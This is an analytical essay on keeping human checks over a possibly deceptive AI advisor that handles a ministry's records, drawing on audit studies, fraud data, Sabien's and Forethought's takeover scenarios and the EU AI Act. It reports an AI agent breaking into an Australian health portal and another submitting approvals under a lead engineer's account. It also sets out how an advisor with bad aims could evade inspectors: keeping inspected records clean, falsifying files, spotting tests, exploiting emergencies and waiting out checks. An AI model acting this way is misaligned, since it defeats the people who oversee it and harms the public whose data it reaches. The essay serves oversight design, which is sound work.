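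The same figures show how large a penalty must be to deter someone who weighs gains against losses. At a 46% chance of discovery, a penalty about 1.2 times the gain is enough. For a single act with a 3% chance of discovery, the penalty must be about 32 times the gain.

Much depends on why inspections fail. Inspectors might miss harmful plans at random, or they might be able to recognise only 30% of them and always miss the rest.

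| Share of steps inspected | Plan discovered, if inspectors miss faults at random | Plan discovered, if they can recognise only 30% of plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 26% |
| 50% | 96% | 30% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 30% |

Hiring more inspectors helps a great deal if they miss faults because they are rushed or unlucky, but the ministry needs inspectors with different knowledge if the current ones can't recognize most harmful plans.

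Inspectors must also discover the plan before it is finished. If the advisor completes one step a month and inspectors check each step a year later, they will have checked only the first eight steps by the time the plan is finished. The chance that they discover the plan by then is 22%.

### Audits of village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the threat of an audit reduces theft in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to use public money to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Before building began, Olken's team told some villages, chosen at random, that auditors would certainly come and would present their findings at an open village meeting.

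After the villages finished, engineers dug samples out of each road to estimate how much material was in it. The team also asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the real cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Olken had four short test roads built to learn how much sand and rock disappears without any theft.

In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7% of the money spent on the main items in the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Both percentages depend on Olken's estimate of normal losses. He puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, although one way of analysing the roads alone gave less than five. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the rest only after the engineers had taken their measurements, but the timing made no significant difference. The threat of an audit, rather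 than anything the auditors corrected, seems to have reduced the theft.

Even so, nearly a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which are rarely enough to convict anyone. Village heads had more to fear from voters. Olken estimates that the audits cut missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

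The auditors examined accounts and inspected roads but did not check who got the jobs, and in the audited villages more jobs went to relatives of project officials. Olken notes that there could be an innocent explanation, such as relatives being more reliable workers. Similarly, an advisor that knew which records inspectors read could keep those records clean and pursue its aims in ways they did not check.

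Olken also tried to involve villagers in the checking by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average, this had little effect. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2020) found that such efforts substantially reduced missing spending in villages where no audit was due and had no effect where one was. They argue that people watch officials less closely when they expect auditors to do it, much as a second nurse may check less carefully after a competent first one.

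### How frauds come to light

An institution that discourages these informal watchers could lose its best source of information. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases that its members have investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

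An AI advisor's plan might produce fewer tips. The association reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, but an AI system doesn't show signs such as nervousness or expensive purchases. The ministry's officials might also have nothing to report, because each would believe that the proposal was sound. The supplier's staff, or a clerk who wonders why the same company keeps winning, might be more likely to notice something.

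The median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Frauds by three or more people lasted as long as frauds by one person, and their median loss was nearly six times as high. A larger group runs a greater risk that someone talks, but its members can also work together to defeat separation of duties, which may offset that risk.

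Organisations that carried out surprise audits found frauds after 8 months, compared with 16 months for those that did not. This suggests that surprise audits help but does not prove it, because organisations that carry them out may be better managed in other ways. The data also exclude frauds that nobody has found, some of which may have lasted far longer.

In 39% of fraud cases the fraudster created false paper documents, and in 33% altered genuine ones. Only 11% involved no concealment. An audit trail is therefore much more useful if the people it covers cannot write or edit it. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank disabled the printer that recorded their orders. An advisor that kept the ministry's files might be able to falsify the records less conspicuously.

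### The signature and the blame

Even a complete and honest record would not show why the advisor wanted the approvers' signatures. But an AI advisor is easier to inspect in one way than a human advisor, who can win someone over at lunch and leave no record. A ministry can keep every word that an AI system writes, including the different versions it sent to different approvers.

Inspectors could also run the advisor again on the same file, with the names of the supplier and a rival swapped. If the advisor then recommended the offer it had previously rejected, although the prices and terms were unchanged, inspectors would have evidence about its motives that approvers' signatures could not provide. The test requires a preserved copy of the system as it was when it gave the advice. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because a deceptive advisor might recognise the test and behave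 well.

Punishment raises a different problem, because it usually falls on the people who signed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for cases where people blame someone for what an automated system did, even though that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone, as summarised by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software controls nearly everything it does.

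The ministry's lawyer could end up in the same position. Her name would be in the file, and an inquiry would ask why she had approved a contract that gave one system access to every tax record. Knowing this might make her more careful, which helps if she can spot the fault. If she can't, punishing her is unfair and does little to prevent the next case. It could even delay discovery, because an official who realises that an advisor has misled her will be less willing to report it if she expects to be blamed.

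The advisor may have nothing to lose, since it has no salary or reputation of the kind that made village heads careful before an election. The ministry can switch it off, but this threat would deter it only if its aims required it to keep running, and perhaps not even then if the plan was nearly complete. The company that built the advisor has money and customers to lose, so making that company liable would threaten people who could change how the advisor behaves.

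Correction, unlike deterrence, works even if the risk of being caught doesn't change the advisor's behavior. Once the ministry finds one deceptive recommendation, it can stop using the advisor and re-examine all the earlier recommendations it has kept. Other institutions that use the same advisor could do the same, but only if somebody told them about the discovery. If 100 ministries used it and each had a 3% chance of catching a deceptive recommendation, at least one would probably do so (95%, if the chances were independent).

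### Eighty-eight days in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned one of its AI agents to research medical spending. The system was an agent rather than an advisor because it could act on computers by itself. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

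| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal, between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
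| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs. It began the review after learning that its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. The evidence had existed from the first day, but it was a tiny part of a record that nobody had yet searched. The Australian government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why.

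For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but did not report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and support laws that make reporting compulsory. Such laws could remove most of the 29-day delay, but shortening the earlier 54 days would require somebody to search the logs sooner.

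OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours until a routine daily check. After reading it, officials took four more days to confirm the weakness and close the portal. They also used their own logs to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI had admitted. After an incident, an audit trail is most useful for this kind of check.

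OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. If the agent had copied them, closing the portal 88 days later would have prevented another visit but would not have recovered the copies. The ministry would have the same problem if its tax files were copied.

### A pause before acting

In Australia the agent benefited from the delay between an act and its discovery. A ministry can use delay to its own advantage by requiring a wait between approving a plan and carrying it out, such as six months between the minister's signature and the transfer of the first record. In that time an approver may have second thoughts, a newspaper may investigate the supplier, or another country that hired the same company may report trouble. If each month brings a 5% chance of news that would change the decision, a six-month wait would prevent a bad decision about 26% of the time,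 and a two-year wait about 71%.

This assumes that someone is looking for the news and can reopen the decision when it arrives. Otherwise the ministry gains nothing from the delay. The ministry could make sure of this by asking every approver to sign again at the end of the wait. A second signature could also weaken the advisor's persuasion, since the AI's effect on opinions in the British experiments had mostly faded within five to ten months. The ministry would have to stop the advisor from making its case again the day before the second signing, perhaps by having approvers reread the original file without a new memo.

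Delay discourages people partly because they are impatient. For someone who values a gain next year at 80% of the same gain today, a three-year wait cuts its value by about half. An AI advisor might not discount the future at all, in which case waiting would not make the gain less valuable to it. The main limit on its patience would be the risk of replacement. If there is a 30% chance each year that the ministry will switch to a different system, the advisor has only about a one-in-three chance of still being in use after three years. That might make it push to move faster, which approvers could notice. But replacement offers little protection if the next system has the same aims.

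A patient advisor could also wait for an emergency, when people are in a hurry and drop many of their usual checks. If there is a 10% chance of an emergency in any year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65%.

### The high-priority lane

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for parliament, explains in *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that British public bodies normally buy goods under regulations meant to ensure fair timetables and open competition. In spring 2020, hospitals urgently needed masks, gowns and other protective equipment, and a normal competition would have taken too long. Civil Service World's *PPE suppliers referred by ministers and civil servants marked 'high priority'* reports that by the end of July the government had awarded more than 8,600 contracts, worth £18 billion, in response to the pandemic.

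Officials created an eight-stage process for checking offers of protective equipment, but they awarded contracts worth £1.5 billion to 71 suppliers before standardising it. They also opened a "high-priority lane" for suppliers recommended by officials, ministers' offices, members of parliament, senior health service staff and other health professionals. The National Audit Office reported that the team in charge considered these leads more credible or more urgent. Local Government Lawyer gives the auditors' figures for both lanes.

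| | Suppliers processed | Suppliers that won contracts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority lane | 493 | 47 | 9.5% |
| Ordinary lane | 14,892 | 104 | 0.7% |

Suppliers in the high-priority lane were about 14 times as likely to win a contract as those in the ordinary lane. A minister's recommendation could have counted for more than the quality of the masks, but the figures do not prove favouritism. A senior doctor may know which manufacturers are reliable, and many of the nearly 15,000 offers in the ordinary lane may have come from people with nothing suitable to sell. The government insisted that suppliers in both lanes went through the same vetting.

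Good records could have helped to settle the question. The Institute for Government's *The government must clean up its act on coronavirus contracts* points out that official guidance required departments to keep a clear audit trail explaining why they had bypassed the normal routes, but auditors often could not find one. Urgency had weakened both the advance checks and the records needed to review the decisions later.

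An advisor that writes for a minister's office would be well placed to get its proposals marked as urgent. It could also have a finished plan ready on the day a crisis begins, when nobody else has had time to write one. The ministry can guard against this by deciding in advance who may declare an emergency and requiring that person to record the reason the same day. It can also make emergency approvals lapse after, say, 60 days unless all five approvers confirm them.

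An expiry date on a contract works well for hospital gowns, because the worst outcome is a warehouse of gowns that nobody can use. It works much less well for the state's records. If a flood in the ministry's data centre led the minister to move the tax files to the supplier for 60 days, the supplier's system could read every file on the first evening, even though the contract would end on time.

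## Will organisations keep the checks as advisors improve?

Officials may suspend checks for a few weeks in an emergency. If an advisor gives good advice for years, they may drop the checks for good, because reviews take time and rarely find a fault. An advisor with bad aims could then avoid having to deceive the ministry's five approvers by being useful until the ministry decided it no longer needed them.

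### Two trading firms

Duncan Sabien's essay *Takeover Not Required* (March 2025) describes how this could happen on a large scale. Sabien argues that AI systems won't have to seize power grids or financial systems, because people will willingly hand over control to save money and lives. He wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants humanity to stop making AI systems more powerful before they are beyond control, but authors in the series speak only for themselves.

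Sabien imagines two investment firms that use equally powerful AI systems to guide day trading. The first has a team that examines every recommendation, asks the AI to explain it and runs tests if the explanation is unclear. The second follows the AI blindly. If the AI reliably outperforms human traders, he argues, the second firm will make far more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

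Some invented figures illustrate how strong this pressure could be. Suppose the AI's trades gain an average of €100 each, apart from a few disastrous ones. The careful firm makes 100 trades a day and catches 70% of the disasters, while the blind firm makes 1,000 and catches none.

| Average cost of disasters, per unchecked trade | Careful firm's daily profit | Blind firm's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
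| None | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| €50 | €8,500 | €50,000 |
| €90 | €7,300 | €10,000 |
| €95 | €7,150 | €5,000 |

The blind firm does better until disasters cost about 93% of what the other trades gain, even before the careful firm pays its reviewers.

The careful firm's position is worse if the losses are rare and large. An average cost of €95 per trade could come from one trade in a million losing €95 million. The blind firm makes about 250,000 trades a year, so it has a 78% chance of avoiding such a loss in any given year. In a year without one, it would earn ten times as much as the careful firm. The careful firm's policy is better in the long run, but its investors may leave before that becomes clear.

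Day trading is an unusually favourable example for Sabien's argument, though. He assumes the AI is reliably better than people, and a trading firm can check this, at least for ordinary trades, because each one soon makes or loses money. The ministry can't check advice about its records that way, because the results may take 20 years to appear.

The blind firm's advantage also comes from making many small decisions quickly, whereas the ministry will move its records only once. Suppose the move would save €10 million a year and a proper review takes six months. The review then costs €5 million in lost savings. If 1% of such proposals are harmful and the review catches 70% of them, it pays for itself when a harmful proposal would do more than about €700 million of damage. Losing control of a country's tax and land records could plausibly cost that much. But the €5 million would appear in this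 year's budget, and the current minister might never have to answer for the damage.

The example leaves out a third kind of firm, which lets small trades through and examines only those large enough to ruin it. Such a firm could trade nearly as fast as the blind one and avoid most of the disasters. This works if people can recognise the dangerous decisions in advance. The size of a position is a good guide in trading, but price may be a poor one in the ministry, where a free log-in system could matter more than an expensive contract.

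Sabien also argues that people will find it hard to go back. If a hospital adopts an AI system and starts saving 200 lives a week instead of 100, anyone who proposes removing the system seems to be proposing 100 more deaths a week. Reinstating a check is easier than removing the system, because the hospital would keep the AI and lose only some speed. But once people are used to getting an answer in a week, a lawyer's six-month review will look like a new delay, even if the ministry had required it for decades.

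### When software signs

A ministry can also lose legal review as a check without anyone deciding to end it, even while the signature is still required. The lawyer might first ask an AI assistant to summarise each file, then to draft her opinion, and later to submit routine approvals for her. When she retires, the ministry might let the assistant take over her role.

Bashi AI, a financial technology startup, required a second person to approve certain changes to its software, according to Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026). Adam Manji, the company's technical lead, examined his own account and found that an AI coding agent had submitted all 86 approvals the account had given to his engineers' changes while the rule applied. He had not recorded which ones he had decided himself and which he had delegated. Of the 263 changes that needed a second person, 71 (27%)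 were approved only by the agent.

GitHub, which hosted the code, logged all these approvals as Manji's own. An inspector would have seen two names on each change and concluded that the two-person rule was working. Pipeline Mag's article, which it labels as AI-generated, summarises Manji's paper about his own small company. A single company's case can't show how common the problem is. The proposed remedy is to give agents separate accounts, so that the record shows who approved what, and to deny them access to the settings that make approval compulsory.

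With separate accounts, the ministry would at least know which of its approvers were software. But it would still lose refusals that come from conscience, rivalry or fear of prison rather than from anything in the file. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. If leaders could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the leader, a very small group might be able to seize power, even in an established democracy. According to the report, competition is likely to drive automation in armies and AI companies, and a crisis could lead governments to deploy such systems in a hurry.

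Forethought's researchers worry mainly about people using AI to seize power, but in one of their scenarios an AI advisor plays a part just by making a recommendation. The head of a government AI project fears that defence officials will misuse his technology, and his AI advisor suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and AI systems do the work that human engineers might have refused to do or reported to the press. The researchers add that if the AI systems were hiding aims of their own, such a coup might last only until those systems took power themselves.

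These scenarios are invented and involve AI systems much more capable than today's, but the same change could affect an ordinary approval chain on a smaller scale. A minister who wants five human approvers to lower their standards must persuade or replace each of them, and any of them may resign in protest or talk to a newspaper. If all five are copies of one AI system, a single employee could change their standards in an afternoon by editing their instructions. The ministry would need several people to approve any change to those instructions, and it should not let the advisor draft the instructions.

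AI approvers could also be better than people in that they don't get tired after fifty requests or worry about promotion. Forethought's researchers want developers to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and independent groups to test whether the systems do. The researchers also recommend that governments buy military AI systems from several providers. The ministry could likewise choose its AI approvers from several providers, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

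Specifying when an AI system should refuse is hard because leaders have legitimate authority, and because laws, orders and moral standards often conflict. People may also be reluctant to let software overrule an elected minister. But a system that always deferred to the minister would provide no check beyond the minister's own signature.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over institutions even if nobody plots or stages a coup. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions will have less reason to listen to people, and people will have less power to object. A lawyer's threat to resign no longer matters to a ministry once software can do her job. How far this goes depends on how much human work AI can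 replace, which remains uncertain.

### What companies have done so far

Most of the recent evidence on whether organisations keep their checks comes from software development. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as AI tools increased output. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* quotes Saoud Khalifah, an executive who explains the pressure much as Sabien does. Khalifah says that a person would need weeks to review the thousands of lines an AI agent can change, which would cancel the gain in productivity. His company sells AI verification, so he has an interest in making this argument, but the drop in human review suggests that others have reached a similar conclusion.

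Companies that make AI systems are removing human checks too. Anthropic, for example, has replaced most permission requests in Claude Code with an automated check. Claude now writes roughly 90% of that tool's code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), and the company says nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of how it works. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review other companies' code.

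Organisations can reduce human review without reducing checking. InfoQ describes one change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which no human team would have had time for. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet company's system, in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine each change for problems such as security flaws and can block a change with a serious fault. Engineers there had often waited hours for a first review from a colleague, and the AI reviewers give them one sooner.

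In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the engineer Danjou describes what a person may still contribute. He says he has not read a full change line by line in weeks. Several AI agents look for faults, and he settles the disputes. Because the agents share an underlying model and its blind spots, he relies on fixed tests that he wrote and read himself, and then takes a final look. He thinks the one thing he can never hand over is what his company knows but has never written down. The ministry's lawyer has this kind of knowledge if she remembers why a similar contract went wrong ten years ago, and the ministry will lose it if she leaves and only software replaces her.

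Amazon has added at least one human check. After a brief disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, the company required a colleague to review access to live systems. Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions for the disruption and denied that AI had caused it.

A second change at Amazon is disputed. In March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that some AI-assisted changes would need a senior engineer's approval. But Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The documents suggest that managers wanted more checking, but they don't establish that the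 approval rule existed.

Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and in that one the AI acted only as an advisor. It gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and the engineer followed it. Amazon describes this as a user error that its systems let spread too far. A second engineer could have caught the mistake by testing the advice, but might have missed it if they had checked the advice against the same wiki.

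A company can require more review while losing some of the people best qualified to do it. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and middle managers made up most of the first round.

Software companies have good reasons to experiment with lighter checks, since they make many small changes and can often undo a bad one quickly. When a shop's checkout stops working, customers complain within minutes, which gives managers a reason to add a check. A harmful plan for the ministry's records might cause no visible failure for years. The software evidence shows that routine human review can shrink quickly under pressure, but it is a weaker guide to how institutions will treat rare decisions with very high stakes.

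### Can markets and liability keep the checks?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor share Sabien's doubt that requiring a person to approve every AI action can last, but they do not think human control will disappear as a result. Organisations can audit a system before they use it and at intervals afterwards, and they can monitor it so that a person steps in when it behaves unexpectedly. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be good business.

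They disagree with Sabien about whether a company can get reliable results without such control. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. A hospital that followed the tool blindly would have done badly, so hospitals had a practical reason to keep checking it. That reason weakens as systems improve, but the danger from an advisor with hidden aims doesn't shrink.

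Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that competition has often led companies to neglect safety, in industries from steamboats to meatpacking. Companies did this because other people bore much of the cost, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves.

Suppose disasters cost the trading firms an average of €95 per unchecked trade, but half of the cost falls on outsiders. The blind firm then earns €52,500 a day and the careful one about €8,600. If the law makes each firm pay for all the damage it causes, the blind firm's daily profit falls to €5,000 and the careful firm's to €7,150, so careful checking becomes more profitable.

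Liability works only if the firm can still pay when a disaster happens. Owners who withdrew the profits every year might leave nothing for the victims, so regulators may also need to require insurance or inspect firms in advance. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced curbs on trading, including automatic halts. Rules like these apply to every firm in the market, so a careful firm does not lose business by obeying them.

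Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main evidence that safety can help a company succeed commercially. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety and did well commercially. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these results. Their comparison covers only four companies, and the outcome for the fourth, Tesla, was still unclear when they wrote. Regulators can also easily see crashes on public roads and respond by withdrawing a licence, but bad advice about where to keep the state's records causes no similarly visible event for them to investigate.

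Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has gone differently from self-driving cars. They also leave military AI out of their analysis of competition, although it is the area that worries Forethought's researchers most. Their case for optimism is therefore strongest for companies that sell to the public, face a regulator and whose harms people can quickly trace to them.

A ministry has no competitors, so it won't lose customers to a safer one or go out of business for taking six months over a decision. It can therefore take longer than a trading firm. Whether it stays careful will depend mostly on politics and law. A minister under pressure to cut spending may want faster approvals, while an opposition party or a court may insist on proper ones.

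### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some human oversight. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard that output and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision.

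Article 14(5) goes further and sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks an office door.

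The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the systems it covers, so this exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

Where the rule applies, it suits the task fairly well, because two people can compare a face with a photograph without understanding how the system found the match. But the Act does not explicitly require the second person to decide without knowing the first one's answer, and an introductory passage says that recording the two verifications automatically in the system's log could be enough. An agency could therefore log two verifications for every match even though only one person had looked carefully. To prevent this, it could hide the first person's answer from the second and occasionally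 plant a false match as a test.

The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties for systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, Article 14(5) does not compel anyone to use a second person, and nobody can measure how well the requirement works in practice.

The ministry's advisor would probably fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as policing, education, employment and access to public services, and general advice on where to store government records does not clearly fall under any of them. Procurement and data protection law would still apply to the move, but the AI Act would probably not require even one official to examine the recommendation.

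A national parliament could fill this gap by writing the five approvals into law for any decision that gives an outside system access to most of the state's records. A minister who wanted to drop one would then have to ask parliament in public. The law could also require the approvers to be people and to stay capable of doing the work. Airlines face a similar problem with automated flight, and The Straits Times notes that they encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time. The ministry's lawyer could likewise review a few files each month without AI.
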